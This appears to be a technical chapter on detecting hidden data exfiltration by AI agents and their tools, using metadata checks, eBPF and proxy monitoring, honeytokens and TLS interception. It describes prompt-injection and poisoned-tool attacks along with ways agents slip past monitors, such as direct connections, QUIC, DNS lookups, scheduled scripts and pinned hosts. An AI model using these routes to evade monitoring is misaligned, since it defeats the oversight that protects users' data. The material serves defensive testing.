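Scanners that can read only a tool's description have a harder task, because a description can be accurate and still lead to a leak. A tool's code normally cannot see the user's conversation unless the agent passes it as an argument. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions that get an agent to choose the tool and include the user's prompt, the conversation history or the list of installed tools in the call. In simulations, agents chose the malicious tool in 86–92% of cases, depending on which data the tool was meant to collect. Claude Code, running a model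 not used in training, chose it in 22 of 100 cases.

Four detectors then examined the descriptions of 200 such tools and 200 harmless ones. They missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. All four look for malicious or injected instructions, but these descriptions contain none and present the extra data as something the tool needs to work well. A reviewer who asked why a weather tool requires the whole conversation might do better, because the description openly requests the data. The experiment did not include a detector that checks whether a tool needs the data it requests.

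### When the declared tool can do anything

Step 1 of the metadata check assumes that a tool's name limits what the tool can do. This assumption fails for the many coding agents that have a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool its harness offered during one session and sort them by ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file, reaching the network or contacting a person.

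The agent listed 143 tools. Only 43 were visible when the session began, and the other 100 appeared after the agent searched for more. A tester who saved the list of declared tools, D, only at the start would have wrongly flagged any of those 100 as undeclared. Saving the list again after each search would avoid these false alarms.

The 43 initial tools covered all ten kinds of effect, partly because one of them was a shell. For each kind, Takashita worked out whether the effect would still be possible if someone removed every tool that produced it except the shell. Five remained possible, including reaching the network and reading secrets stored in the agent's environment. The other five, such as publishing something or messaging a person, required credentials that the shell did not have.

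An agent with such a shell can therefore send out a passport number without using an undeclared tool. Both D and an honest R contain the shell, and the same entry would appear if the agent had only listed the files in a folder. A tester would need to see the command itself, which is in the harness log, or the traffic it produced.

Takashita's counts come from a single session. The agent classified its tools from their descriptions, and nobody tested them. The inventory also leaves out permission settings, which can block individual calls. The counts may well differ for other agents, but any shell with network access can send data.

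### What metadata checks do catch

A tester can run metadata checks with little effort before giving the agent any personal data. They work well when the evidence is in the metadata, as it is with poisoned descriptions. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains, found 310 public agent cards, and used real cards to build a test set of 660 cards, some manipulated and some not. The manipulations included hidden instructions to the agent reading the card, exaggerated claims, and skills that did not fit the agent's stated purpose. The best language model caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones.

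That result depends heavily on the model and the attack. On a second set of 260 artificial cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the manipulations. The descriptions in ContextLeak, which a training process had optimised to sound useful, evaded nearly every detector. Scanning descriptions is therefore a good way to filter out crude attacks, but a clean scan is weak evidence that there is no careful one.

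Changed definitions are easier to catch because detecting a change doesn't require interpreting the text. When a user approves a tool, the client can store a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint computed from the name, description and input format. The client recomputes the hash each time it fetches the tool list, and any edit changes the result. This stops a server from replacing a harmless description with a poisoned one after approval. Every honest correction also triggers an alarm that someone has to review.

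A list of approved servers is simpler still. The client refuses to connect to any server not on the list, so an agent cannot pick up an unknown tool mid-task. Shi and colleagues recommend using such lists, checking tool descriptions against code, and restricting where tools may send sensitive data.

These protections could have missed the malicious version of postmark-mcp, which added a blind copy to every email. That change requires no new tool, input or description, so the tool definition could have stayed the same as in the last harmless version, and its hash would then have matched. The package would also have stayed on the list of approved servers for anyone who had approved an earlier version.

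Locking the package itself to an earlier version would have helped. The user would not have received 1.0.16 automatically, and a reviewer who compared the code of the two versions before upgrading could have seen the added recipient. This works only for software that the user installs. If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can change the code at any time without changing the name, description or version number.

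## Choosing where to observe the agent

How much a tester can observe depends mainly on who runs the machines where the agent's tools execute. A tester who runs them herself can record the programs, files and connections involved, and block any traffic that avoids her monitor. If the supplier runs them, she can record only her own exchange with the supplier and has to look elsewhere for signs of a data transfer.

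The best place to observe an agent can differ from tool to tool. A coding agent may run commands on the user's laptop while its web search runs on the supplier's servers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The same skill runs in an isolated environment when a developer uses it through Anthropic's Claude API, but can run with the user's full local rights in Claude Code. Skills don't have to declare what they need, so neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the isolation is adequate.

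A tester can often find out where a tool runs by asking the agent to fetch a page from a web server she controls. The server's log shows the address the request came from. If the address belongs to her own network, the tool's traffic passes through that network, where she can record it. If it belongs to a data centre she doesn't use, someone else's machine made the request.

### Observation points on the tester's machines

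The harness log shows which tool calls the model issued and, if it includes the conversation, why. How useful the log is depends on how much detail it keeps. The security firm Bishop Fox points out that if a log records only that a page-fetching tool ran, a harmless request for documentation and an attack on an internal server leave identical entries.

Some logs stay empty even when data leaks. In Mitiga Labs' *007*, researchers at a security company gave the coding agent Cursor a skill that appeared to help with writing software tests. The agent wrote the tests, pushed the entire project to a public repository that the researchers controlled, and delivered a polished summary. A file called `skill-audit.log` was still empty after two runs. The researchers don't describe testing a harmless skill for comparison, so the file might stay empty whatever a skill does, but anyone who relied on it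 would have missed the leak either way. The company's later report, *PromptLogger*, describes six cases from public repositories in which instruction files sent out prompts, credentials and other data, often with an empty audit log.

Operating-system monitoring doesn't depend on the harness's logs. To open a file, start another program or make a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, administrators can use a feature called eBPF to attach small programs to these calls, and the kernel runs them each time a call occurs. Before loading one of these small programs, the kernel checks that it will finish and cannot corrupt memory, which makes eBPF safe enough for live systems.

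For the travel agent, an eBPF monitor would record that the process running `book_flight` connected to the airline and then to the third host, but not that a traveller had asked for a morning flight. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds this context by also capturing the agent's exchange with its model. It links an action to a model response using three clues: the process descends from the agent, the action follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a file name, web address or command from the response reappears in the system call.

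In a test, AgentSight monitored a coding agent that followed a planted instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 recorded events into 37, and a language model that read them concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. This single staged attack shows that the method can work, but it does not give a detection rate. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

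An agent can also cause a transfer after it has stopped running. If it writes a script and schedules it for later, the system's scheduler will start the script as a process that does not descend from the agent, so AgentSight will miss it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each file the agent writes with the model interaction that led to it. A process that later opens the file inherits the label. In two case studies, the labels connected delayed actions to the interactions that caused them, and the monitor slowed tasks by at most 8%. The researchers have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated processes or fail to reach the right ones.

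A local proxy is a program on the agent's machine that receives other programs' web requests and forwards them. Once it can decrypt the traffic, it can record the full address and content of each request. A network gateway is a separate device or virtual machine that all outgoing traffic has to cross. It also catches traffic from programs that bypass the proxy, but it can trace traffic only to a machine, so it cannot distinguish between agents that share one. Giving each agent its own virtual machine helps with this.

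| Observation point | Sees | Misses | Must trust | Link to process and tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Tool names, arguments, results, sometimes the conversation | What a tool's code does | The harness and anyone who can edit its log | Records the tool call itself but not the connections that follow |
| Operating-system monitor | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Purpose; content, unless it reads data before encryption | The kernel and anyone with administrator rights | Identifies the process; infers the tool call from process descent, timing and matching text |
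| Local proxy | Each request sent through it, with content if decrypted | Programs that bypass it | The proxy and whatever directs traffic to it | Can look up the process by its local port; infers the tool call from timing |
| Network gateway | All traffic that crosses it, with content if decrypted | Activity inside the machine; traffic on other routes | The gateway and the network's routing | Identifies only the machine; infers the tool call from timing |

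None of these shows what happens after data reaches a tool server on another company's machine.

### Keeping the monitor outside the agent's control

An agent that can run commands can change settings and stop programs, as far as its user account allows. It might do this without hostile intent, for example by removing a proxy setting to get a failing download to work.

In *Connection Escrow*, Gopalakrishna (2026) tested how much protection a proxy setting gives. He configured an agent's environment to use a proxy that refused every request, then had the agent contact a forbidden server through an ordinary web request and through a direct connection. The proxy blocked the web request, but the direct connection bypassed it and the server received the data. When he replaced the proxy with a check in the kernel, both attempts failed.

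This comparison shows only that an optional proxy is unsafe. A firewall rule can force every connection from the agent's user account through a proxy. Gopalakrishna built a version of his system that uses such a rule, and it passed all 33 security checks that applied to it. The rule is reliable only if the agent has no administrator rights, because an agent with them could start a process under a different account.

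The kernel version holds each connection before any data leaves. When a process tries to connect, an eBPF program redirects the attempt to a local interceptor, which identifies the process and requests approval from a separate verifier. The interceptor releases the connection only if it receives a signed approval for that connection before a deadline. If the verifier rejects the request, crashes or takes too long, the connection fails. The agent cannot approve its own requests because the interceptor also holds and rejects any attempt to reach the verifier. The check added 4.3 milliseconds to a typical connection on the test machine, which is little compared with tool calls that take hundreds of milliseconds or more.

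The system handles only IPv4, the older of the two internet address formats, and an attacker with administrator rights on the host machine can remove it. Its evaluation used one machine and attacks that its developer chose.

Monitoring also has to start before the agent does. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists a since-fixed flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted the project. A tester who started recording when the agent asked for that confirmation would have missed the transfer.

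If a monitor runs on many machines, whoever reads its records needs to know that nobody has altered them. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) addresses this with attestation, in which a monitor signs evidence for someone else to check. The paper's system, AEGIS, runs on shared research computers and signs a summary every second of the files an agent has opened, how much data it has moved and the connections it has made. A central verifier compares the summary with a profile of what the agent's task allows. The signature protects the summary from later changes, but the verifier will still accept an action that the profile wrongly permits.

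AEGIS detected all four types of attack that its developers tried, though one detection depended on an optional list of known attack patterns. A conventional data-loss-prevention tool, which inspects outgoing traffic, detected two of the four types when tested on recorded versions of the same attacks. AEGIS raised no alarms on 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 7%, even if each action counts as an independent test.

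The alarms came about half a second after each attack began, when 50 to 519 bytes had already left. For three of the four attacks, that was as much as the attack sent in total in a separate simulated run. An email address and a passport number fit into 50 bytes, so a monitor like this can detect a small transfer but will often be too late to stop it.

### Blocking traffic that avoids the monitor

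A capture with no transfer in it is good evidence against exfiltration only if data could not have left by another route. The tester should deny outbound traffic by default and allow only connections that pass the monitor. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends this for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Agents may contact the internal name server, a gateway for their tools and a short list of outside hosts, usually only the one that serves the model. If a task needs wider access, the traffic should go through an inspecting proxy and require approval. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), only some agents have even basic network filtering.

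A list of permitted hosts can still be too broad. The stolen project in the Mitiga demonstration went to GitHub, which many coding agents need for their normal work. A rule that allows only the company's own repositories, instead of all of GitHub, could have stopped the leak. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that can apply such rules because it checks the path and type of each request inside the encrypted connection. If the rules change during a run, the proxy closes every connection it opened under the old ones.

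An agent can also leak data through name lookups by putting the data in the name it looks up. Before a program connects to a host, it normally asks a name server for the host's address, and that server may forward the query to one run by the host's owner. Gopalakrishna's system sends all lookups through one approved name server, but that server still forwards queries to the outside. A tester should therefore record the lookups even if she blocks the connections that follow.

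Blocking protects real data but can spoil a test. If the monitor refuses a connection before the agent sends its request, the tester may learn the name of the host but not what the agent would have sent. The agent might also behave differently after the failure. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that records what it would have blocked and lets it through. A tester can use such a mode at little risk to anyone's privacy if the personal data is invented. If the data is real, she should block the connection, even though she will learn less.

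### Tool calls or network traffic

Researchers disagree about whether to check an agent's tool calls or its network traffic. Controls on the agent's actions have received more attention. Of the 39 papers on execution security in Rashidi's survey, six deal mainly with access control and one with outbound traffic.

A monitor that reads tool calls can act before a call runs, and it can compare the call with the user's request. Bao and colleagues point out that changing a computer's schedule of automatic jobs may be helpful or malicious, depending on what the user asked for. The SilentCall monitor used this context to reduce false alarms. Rashidi describes Open Agent Passport, a system that checks each call against a policy before it runs. Under a strict policy, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 74.6% to 0%, provided nobody had compromised the checking software.

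Zheng and colleagues note that a tool-level monitor may record a successful "execute script" call without recording what the script did. Lists of forbidden commands are also easy to get around. Another study in Rashidi's survey collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

An advantage of monitoring the network is that data sent to an outside party has to cross it, whatever the tool or command is called. But a network monitor often has no record of why the data was sent, so it cannot determine whether an airline needed the passport number it received.

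Rashidi found no shared benchmark that compares isolation with access control, so the published success rates do not show which approach stops more attacks. For hidden transfers, though, the two approaches fail in different ways. Hidden code in `book_flight` can leave the tool call unchanged, so improving the tool-call monitor would not reveal it. A network monitor may capture the transfer without establishing whether it was allowed, but the tester still has the request and can look for an explanation in the harness log or the supplier's contract. The network is therefore the better choice for a tester who can run only one monitor to find undeclared transfers. Tool-call checks are more useful for stopping a bad action in time and for explaining a transfer already found.

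### Finding agents that nobody registered

These monitors cover only the machines they are installed on. Employees also run agents that their company has never approved, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how to find these agents on Windows computers. A company's network monitor may detect an encrypted connection to a model supplier but not identify the program that made it. It also misses laptops on other networks and models that run entirely on a laptop.

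A detector can look for programs that keep a connection open and run commands, but ordinary developer tools also do this. Canale and Soulis define a behavioural twin as a program that acts exactly like an agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI. Any detector that looks only at behaviour must give an agent and its twin the same result. In their test, two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin.

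Their own program, Agent Detector, also identifies the remote service and looks for installed products and configuration files. They ran 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, some of them built to resemble the agents, five times each on one workstation. Agent Detector found every agent in most runs and flagged none of the harmless lookalikes. The sample is small.

The program has trouble detecting agents that run briefly or intermittently, because it often identifies a service from the computer's DNS cache, where entries may last only one to five minutes. An agent that ran intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, hourly scanning would have about a 96% chance of finding such an agent at least once in eight hours, but an agent that always runs between scans would never be detected. The program also missed agents inside a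 Linux environment on the same computer and agents that reached their model through an unknown intermediary.

Agent Detector can show that an agent is present but not whether it has leaked anything. It gives a company a list of agents to monitor, but misses those that run entirely in a supplier's cloud because they leave no trace on the laptop.

### Agents on the supplier's machines

A hosted agent, such as Muse or dots, makes its searches, tool calls and onward transfers from the supplier's machines, so a gateway or proxy on the customer's side cannot record them. If the customer decrypted their own traffic, they would see only what they sent and what came back.

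Some suppliers provide an audit log, but it may not have enough detail to reveal exfiltration. Bishop Fox describes an attack in which a crafted email or document caused Microsoft's Copilot to send out company data, including chat logs and files. In the standard audit logs, the theft looked like routine Copilot activity.

Attestation is another option, but it requires the supplier's cooperation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies it to routers, services that pass a developer's requests to model suppliers. The router's software runs in a protected area of the processor, and the hardware can sign a statement identifying that software, so customers can confirm they are connected to the version they expect. For a hosted agent, this would help only if someone had examined that version for undisclosed transfers, and it would not cover tools on other companies' machines.

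Without that cooperation, the tester can still watch for the data to turn up elsewhere. She gives the agent a seeded value, a unique, invented piece of personal data, and waits for someone to use it. Security specialists have long used the same idea against intruders. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with formalising the concept of honeytokens, which include fake accounts, database records and credentials. It also describes honeywords, which are decoy entries in a password database that trigger an alarm when a thief logs in with one.

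The tester needs data whose use she can observe. An invented passport number doesn't work, because nobody will notify her if a company stores it. She also has to rule out harmless reasons for any use she observes.

| Seeded value | Observable use | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A message from an unexpected sender | A spammer guessed the address |
| Account login | A login from an unfamiliar location | The agent logged in as part of its task |
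| Cloud credential | A request made with the credential | The agent checked whether it worked |
| Link to a private page | A visit to the page | A mail or chat program fetched a preview |

Each agent should receive its own values, preferably new ones for each test, so that any use of a value can be traced to a single run. A random email address is hard to guess. The tester can estimate how much stray mail to expect by creating a second random address and giving it to nobody.

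In the travel agent test, the airline also receives the email address used for the booking and might pass it on. To check for this, the tester can book a similar flight directly with the airline, using a different address. If both addresses later receive mail from the same data broker, the airline is the likely source. If only the address given to the agent does, the agent or its supplier is the more likely source. One pair of bookings is weak evidence, because a company may not contact every address it buys, so she should repeat the comparison.

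Bait is easier to interpret when the task doesn't require it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) puts false credentials in the text the model reads and keeps the real ones in a separate store that only the tools use. A legitimate task never needs the false credentials, so their appearance anywhere else is suspicious. The study monitors the model's internals and does not consider malicious suppliers, but a tester can use the same separation with a hosted agent, for instance by leaving a false credential in a document that the agent has to read for another reason.

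### Seeded credentials in 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) used seeded credentials to test services they could not inspect. They bought access to 28 model-API routers and collected 400 free ones. A router can read everything that passes through it, including any passwords or keys from a developer's files. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the study, the researchers ran an isolated coding agent through each router and carried out every tool call that came back.

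Seventeen routers touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers owned and were monitoring. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet after receiving the wallet's private key. Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into responses.

According to the blog post, all 17 were free routers, which would be 4.25% of the free ones. If paid routers misused credentials at the same rate, a sample of 28 would include none that did so about 30% of the time, so this result does not show that paid routers are safer.

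Routers are not agents, and the ones in this study were often free services from public communities, so the rate does not apply to established suppliers of hosted agents. But the study shows that the method works from outside. The researchers did not need a router's code, logs or outbound traffic to learn that someone had used a credential they had sent through it.

The researchers could not always learn who had used a leaked credential, because leaked credentials can spread. In a related experiment, a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens, the word fragments that model suppliers bill for. A unique seeded value shows which service received it, but the person who eventually uses it may be several steps removed from that service.

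### When nobody uses the seeded value

If the tester sees no use of the value, a transfer may still have taken place. A recipient may have stored the data, used it in a way she cannot see, or not used it yet. In the router study, the researchers noticed 17 routers using a credential, but every router that carried one could have kept a copy.

A tester can weigh the lack of a signal as she would an agent's silent report. Let u be the probability that she would observe a use if a leak had occurred. If harmless agents never trigger a signal, the likelihood ratio is 1 − u. With a prior of 1%, the probability of a leak falls to about 0.5% if u = 50%, but only to about 0.9% if u = 10%. She can't estimate u from the router study, because nobody knows how many routers kept a credential without using it.

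The value of u also depends on who receives the data. A thief has an obvious reason to try a cloud credential, while an analytics company that receives a traveller's email address may never email her. Seeded values are therefore better at revealing theft than at revealing undisclosed analytics. Planting ten values instead of one helps less than it might seem, because a recipient who ignores one will probably ignore the others.

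A test can also miss malicious behaviour by failing to trigger it. The blog post reports that one router waited for 50 requests before inserting malicious code. Another inserted it only when an agent was working without human approval on projects in certain programming languages. A short test would have missed the first router, and a test that always required human approval would have missed the second.

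*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examined 1,686 responses from similar services and confirmed no malicious insertions, which puts the rate under its test conditions below 0.18% with 95% confidence. But the requests contained no secrets and the researchers ran no tools, so the tests would not have triggered a service that acts only when there is something worth stealing. The researchers state that their limit does not cover such cases.

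A tester who sees no signal should record which values she planted, which tasks the agent performed and how long she watched, and report the result as "no observed use" under those conditions.

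## Reading an agent's encrypted traffic

Most of what a monitor records is unreadable at first, because programs send nearly all web traffic over Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol that encrypts the data two computers exchange. To find a passport number in that traffic, a tester has to decrypt the traffic or copy the data before it is encrypted. If she can do neither, she can still learn something from the details that TLS leaves visible.

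### What TLS hides

Suppose `book_flight` sends the traveller's details to the third host. It looks up the host's address, opens a connection and sends a ClientHello, the opening message of TLS. This message normally contains the host's name in clear text because the server needs it to choose the right certificate (Bortzmeyer, 2026, *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello*). An observer on the network can therefore see the host's name, address and port, along with the size, direction and timing of each packet. The request's path and headers stay hidden, as does its body, which contains the passport number.

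A monitor that records only system calls captures even less. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending data to an attacker look the same at this level, because both are connections to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

Packet sizes can rule out large transfers. A connection that sent 3 kilobytes did not carry a 5-megabyte video. But the headers of two ordinary requests can differ in length by more than an email address and a passport number combined, so size almost never rules out a small leak.

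### Intercepting the traffic

Before a program sends anything private over TLS, it checks the server's certificate, a signed statement that links a hostname to an encryption key. The program accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to a certificate authority on its trusted list.

To intercept TLS traffic, the tester creates her own certificate authority and adds it to the list of authorities that the agent's machine trusts. When a tool connects to an airline's server, her proxy makes its own connection to the server, reads the names in the real certificate, and issues a new certificate with those names, signed by the test authority. *About Certificates* describes this step for mitmproxy, a widely used proxy. The tool accepts the new certificate and encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts the request, records it, encrypts it again and forwards it to the server.

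The order of the steps matters, because a request sent before the setup is complete may go unrecorded.

1. **Isolate the agent.** The tester gives it a separate virtual machine or container, so that other people's traffic stays out of the capture. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, a dataset of agents' network traffic, ran each task in its own virtual network for a similar reason.
2. **Install the test certificate authority.** The operating system's list is often not enough. Python libraries, Node.js and Java can each use their own list, and so can every container.
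3. **Force the traffic through the proxy.** *WAREX* (2025), a tool for testing the reliability of web agents, uses proxy settings for Python agents and can also redirect all of a machine's traffic with firewall rules. AgentBouncer goes further and denies every connection except those to the proxy and those that stay inside the agent's environment.
4. **Block QUIC.** This newer protocol carries encrypted web traffic over UDP, a different transport from the one most web proxies handle, so a program that uses it can bypass the proxy. Yuan and colleagues blocked UDP traffic on port 443 for this reason. Most programs then fall back to ordinary TLS.
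5. **Record packets alongside decrypted requests.** The packet record includes name lookups and connections that the proxy never handled. Yuan and colleagues add each decrypted request to the packet record by its timestamp and keep the original packets. Replacing packets with the requests they seem to belong to could delete the wrong ones, because the match is not always unique.
6. **Confirm coverage.** The tester sends a known request from every environment in which a tool can run and checks that she can read it.

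Yuan and colleagues also remove traffic unrelated to the tool, such as package updates. This makes the record easier to analyse, but a tester looking for hidden transfers should keep an unfiltered copy, because a malicious package could send data while appearing to check for updates.

### Testing the coverage

A network proxy can cover tools written in any programming language. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) uses one configuration for an agent that switches between a browser, a custom web client and retrieval through MCP. But each of these tools may have its own list of trusted certificate authorities, so a proxy that works with one may not work with the others.

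The tester can write a short script for each environment, such as the shell, Python, the browser and each MCP server. Each script posts a different invented string to a server she controls. The test succeeds if the string reaches her server, appears in the proxy's decrypted record, and travelled over a connection listed in the packet record. If the string reaches her server but is missing from the proxy's record, that environment has a route around the proxy.

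The tester can also check that a direct connection bypassing the proxy fails. Another request, with a body of several megabytes and the invented string at the end, can show whether the monitor truncates long requests. The tester should repeat all of these tests whenever the agent or one of its tools updates itself.

### When decryption fails

Certificate pinning is a common obstacle. A pinned program accepts only a particular certificate or key for a host, regardless of which authorities it trusts, and therefore rejects the proxy's substitute certificate. Developers use pinning to protect users from this kind of interception, so it is not a sign of bad intent.

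Pinning and an incomplete setup can produce the same log entry, a handshake that the tool broke off. The coverage test helps distinguish them. If a Python tool rejects the proxy's certificate for every host, Python probably does not trust the test authority. If the known request succeeds and only connections to the third host fail, pinning is more likely.

A tester can sometimes bypass the pinning check by modifying the program or intercepting the function that performs the check. *mopri* (2026), a framework for analysing mobile apps, describes both. Both methods require a copy of the program and permission to change it, and the modified program may behave differently from the one that customers use.

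Interception can also fail when a server requires the client to prove its identity with a certificate. The proxy does not have the tool's private key, so the server refuses its connection. In *Https with custom ca bundle*, a thread on mitmproxy's forum, a user reported that the proxy could not establish TLS with an internal wiki and that the log showed only a handshake failure. A reply suggested missing client certificates, and the user confirmed that the company's applications required them. A tester who has the certificate and its key can give them to the proxy.

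Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the host's name from someone who only watches the network. Under the standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026), the client encrypts the ClientHello with the server's public key. A readable outer message still contains a name, but it may be that of a hosting company that serves thousands of sites. The client must first obtain the key, which it can do through a name lookup described in a companion standard (IETF, 2026). A tester who runs the name server can withhold the key, and the client will then normally send the real name unencrypted, unless it uses its own encrypted lookup service, which the tester would have to block.

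| Obstacle | What the records contain | What the tester can try |
|---|---|---|
| Test authority not trusted | The tool rejects the proxy's certificate for every host | Add the authority to the tool's own list |
| Certificate pinning | The tool rejects it for some hosts, but the known request succeeds | Capture before encryption, or modify the tool if permitted |
| Client certificate | The server refuses the proxy's connection | Give the proxy the certificate and key |
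| QUIC | Packets on UDP port 443, with no matching request at the proxy | Block UDP port 443 |
| Encrypted Client Hello | Only the hosting company's name | Withhold the key in name lookups |
| Traffic that is not web traffic | Often only a host and a port | Use a decoder for that protocol, or block it |

The tester can also create a gap herself if pinning breaks a tool that the task needs and she sets the proxy to ignore certain hosts. mitmproxy's *Ignoring Domains* recommends this when the contents of a connection are unimportant, and says that the proxy passes such traffic on unmodified. The tool works again, but she can't read what it sends to those hosts.

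### Unreadable connections are unknown

Suppose the travel agent makes 40 connections during a test. The tester decrypts 37 of them and finds no unexpected personal data, but the other three go to a pinned host that she has excluded from interception. She should report the result for the 37, state that the contents of the other three are unknown, and list the host, time and size of each of those three. She should not call the whole run clean, because she has not read all of the traffic.

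A developer who wants to hide a transfer can use certificate pinning to make that connection unreadable, so the unreadable connections are not a random sample. If an agent makes 40 connections and the 37 readable ones are harmless, that is only weak evidence that the other three are harmless too.

Researchers may be unable to decrypt traffic from most of the apps they study. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), an audit of mental-health apps, captured traffic from 20 apps on a phone and could decrypt it for only eight, even with a program that removes common forms of pinning. For the other 12, the researchers could identify the companies the apps contacted but not what they sent, so the study reported which third parties each app contacted and made no claim about the identifiers each tracker received.

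If the tool rejects the proxy's certificate and closes the connection, it has not sent its request. The tester can record this as "blocked before sending" rather than as a transfer that could not be read, although the tool may try again later by another route.

### Capturing data before encryption

A monitor inside the operating system can avoid the certificate problem. Many programs use OpenSSL or a related library for TLS. They pass readable text to the function `SSL_write`, which encrypts it for sending, and get decrypted replies from `SSL_read`. AgentSight, the monitor from Zheng and colleagues, uses eBPF to copy the text as it passes through these two functions.

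The tool still connects directly to the real server and checks the real certificate, so neither pinning nor client certificates prevent monitoring. The monitor seems to add little delay. Bao and colleagues report that, with file labelling off, AgentLoupe's capture changed the average duration of three tasks by between −0.1% and +3.1%. The negative figure presumably reflects ordinary variation between runs.

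The main weakness is that the monitor has to find the right functions in every program. *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (eunomia-dev, 2026) describes a new version of Claude Code that came with its own built-in copy of the TLS library and without the labels that identify functions. The existing monitor from AgentSight's developers ran for ten seconds and captured nothing, which a tester could easily have taken to mean that the agent had sent nothing.

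The developers found the functions by comparing the program with a public build of the same underlying software. They then captured status messages and logs, some of which went to the monitoring company Datadog, but no conversations with the model. The conversations were missing because nobody had submitted a new message during the capture, though for a while the developers suspected a second encryption path. A coverage test can fail in the same way, so the tester should check that her known request was sent while the monitor was running.

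Later versions of AgentSight automatically locate built-in TLS libraries for several popular agents, but other gaps remain. The maker of Heron, a similar monitor, states on the product-launch site Product Hunt that capture at the TLS library does not automatically cover programs that use Go's standard TLS library or a common Rust one. Such programs never call the two functions. *mopri* notes that this method also misses unencrypted traffic and the lower-level details of the connection.

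A monitor may also keep only part of what it captures. AgentLoupe limits each record to about 128 kilobytes and marks any it cuts short. Its developers say it stores text that it recognises as prompts, model responses or tool calls, so the body of a request from `book_flight` to the third host might not be in the record.

For finding undeclared transfers, a proxy with forced routing is the better starting point, because even programs the tester doesn't know about have to send their traffic through it. The tester can then use capture before encryption for programs whose certificate pinning stops the proxy from reading their traffic. Zheng and colleagues prefer capture before encryption because they find it more efficient and manageable than a proxy, which is reasonable for following one agent's exchange with its model.

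### What encrypted traffic reveals

Statistical methods can recognise some agents and tasks even when their traffic cannot be decrypted. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, which works from encrypted traffic between users and hosted agents. An agent that draws an image, for example, sends some text, pauses, then sends a large burst of data. AgentPrint counts the packets and bytes in each short time slice and gives the counts to a neural network trained on labelled examples.

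AgentPrint identified 50 agents with a macro F1 of 0.866, the average of the agents' individual F1 scores. It distinguished five kinds of behaviour with a macro F1 of 0.924. The 0.866 applies when every agent in the test also appears in the training data. When the test included unfamiliar agents, the median score stayed above 0.80. However, the researchers wrote prompts that reliably triggered each agent's main function, and traffic from casual use would probably be harder to recognise.

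ANT covers agents that run on the user's side. Li and colleagues recorded 3,114 task runs, from answering questions to attacking a deliberately vulnerable website, and tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods. The methods were given packet sizes, directions and timing, but not addresses.

| What the method had to recognise | Accuracy of the 13 methods |
|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless run | All above 90% |
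| Type of task, out of five | 43.1–72.7% |
| Individual step, out of 47 groups | 35.5–46.2% (eight methods tested) |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the test set had 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. A program that called every run harmless would be right 90.4% of the time. One method had exactly this accuracy and caught three of the malicious runs. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Some did much better. Deep Fingerprinting, for example, caught 17 and wrongly flagged two harmless runs, though 20 malicious runs are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely.

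Detection also depended on the type of misuse. Four methods detected nearly all website attacks, which involve distinctive scanning, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox. The traffic from those runs resembles ordinary programming. A hidden upload of an email address would probably be at least as hard to detect, since it may add only one small request.

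Recognising a task does not show that the agent sent personal data. Two runs of the travel agent could differ only in what they send to the third host as a passport number, with one sending a real number and the other a meaningless code of the same length. The encrypted packets would have the same sizes and could have the same timing, so no method that uses only size and timing could identify which run leaked a passport number. ANT cannot be used to test whether a method detects such leaks either, because it was deliberately created without real accounts or personal data.

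The name of an unexpected host is often more useful than a traffic pattern, because the tester then has someone to ask. Classifiers can also look for known attack patterns in traffic, even if it hasn't been decrypted. A later section covers how well ShieldNet does this.

### What interception costs

A monitor that can find leaked personal data also collects it. AgentSight's documentation warns that captures can contain prompts, responses and headers, and advises users to treat them as sensitive. The captures that eunomia-dev describes included the authorisation headers that Claude Code uses to identify its user. A tester who leaves these logs exposed could cause a worse leak than the one she was looking for, because someone who copied such a header might be able to use the account until the credential expired.

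Test accounts with invented data avoid most of this risk. They also make detection easier, because the tester knows which values to search for. If she must use real data, she should redact the records after the detector has examined them, because filtering out passport numbers any earlier would remove the evidence that they leaked.

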